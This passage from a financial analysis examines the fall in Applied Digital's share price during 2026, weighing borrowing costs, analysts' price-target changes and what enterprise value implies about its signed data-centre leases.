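The cost of debt is a stronger explanation, partly because it applies to every campus. If the interest rate on the debt still to be raised were 9.25% instead of 7%, the five finished campuses would leave about 40% less each year for shareholders and debt repayment, even if every tenant paid in full.

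The effect of borrowing costs is also hard to separate from the sector's decline, because IREN, CoreWeave and the former miners all need outside money to build, and nervous lenders would hurt them all at once. The 20-point gap that had opened by October may reflect how much Applied Digital still had to raise relative to its size, but the share prices alone can't confirm that.

### Analysts' price targets

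A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will cost in about a year. After the May lease, Citizens raised its target from $40 to $60 and Lake Street from $55 to $70. Needham, which had set its target at $51 six days earlier, raised it to $66. The average target rose from $44.67 on 20 May to $54.71 two days later, according to Benzinga's *Applied Digital Shares Slump Friday Despite Landmark AI Campus Lease* (2026), and to $67.67 by mid-June.

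Analysts' price targets fell much more slowly than the share price. In early autumn, when the shares traded at about $24, Google listed an average target of $60.07 from nine analysts, with a range from $22 to $83. The highest target was almost four times the lowest, even though the contract fixed the rent.

Two firms cut their price targets in November despite the new lease. Lucid Capital lowered its target from $83 to $40 on the day of the announcement, and Roth, whose target had been $65 in April, went from $35 to $28 a day later, according to Scott. Needham and JonesTrading both stayed at $70, nearly six times the closing price on 24 November.

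Lucid kept its "Buy" rating, and even its lower target would require the shares to more than triple. Scott calculates that $40 a share values Applied Digital at about six times the revenue analysts expect in the year to May 2028. The shares have averaged 11 times expected revenue over the past three years, so reaching the target depends mainly on the rent starting on time.

### What the price says about the leases

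Lenders and preferred investors are paid before common shareholders, so the share price moves by a larger percentage than the value of the whole company. That value, roughly the market value of the shares plus debt and preferred equity minus cash, was about $16.4 billion in late May and $9.1 billion in late November, using the balance sheets for the end of May and the end of August. It fell about 45%, while the shares fell about 73%.

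Investors could still trust the signed leases after a 45% fall in the share price. At the May peak, the market value was more than 30 times the $410 million a year that the five campuses might leave for shareholders and debt repayment if new debt carries 7% interest. Nobody would pay that much for a fixed set of leases with 15-year terms, so the price must have included large expected profits from campuses that Applied Digital had not yet leased. Investors could give up on those profits without doubting that the tenant at Polaris Forge 3 will pay.

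At $12.22, the multiple was about 9, or 15 if the new debt carried 9.25% interest. Those multiples are more ordinary for income that is several years away and depends on finishing the buildings. Investors may expect most of the rent to arrive but be unsure how much of it will go to lenders. They may also see a large profit if everything works and a real chance of losing everything.

The market price of Applied Digital's notes would help to tell these explanations apart. Noteholders gain nothing from future campuses and only need enough rent to cover their interest and principal, so a sharp fall in the notes would be much better evidence than a fall in the share price that investors doubted the leases.
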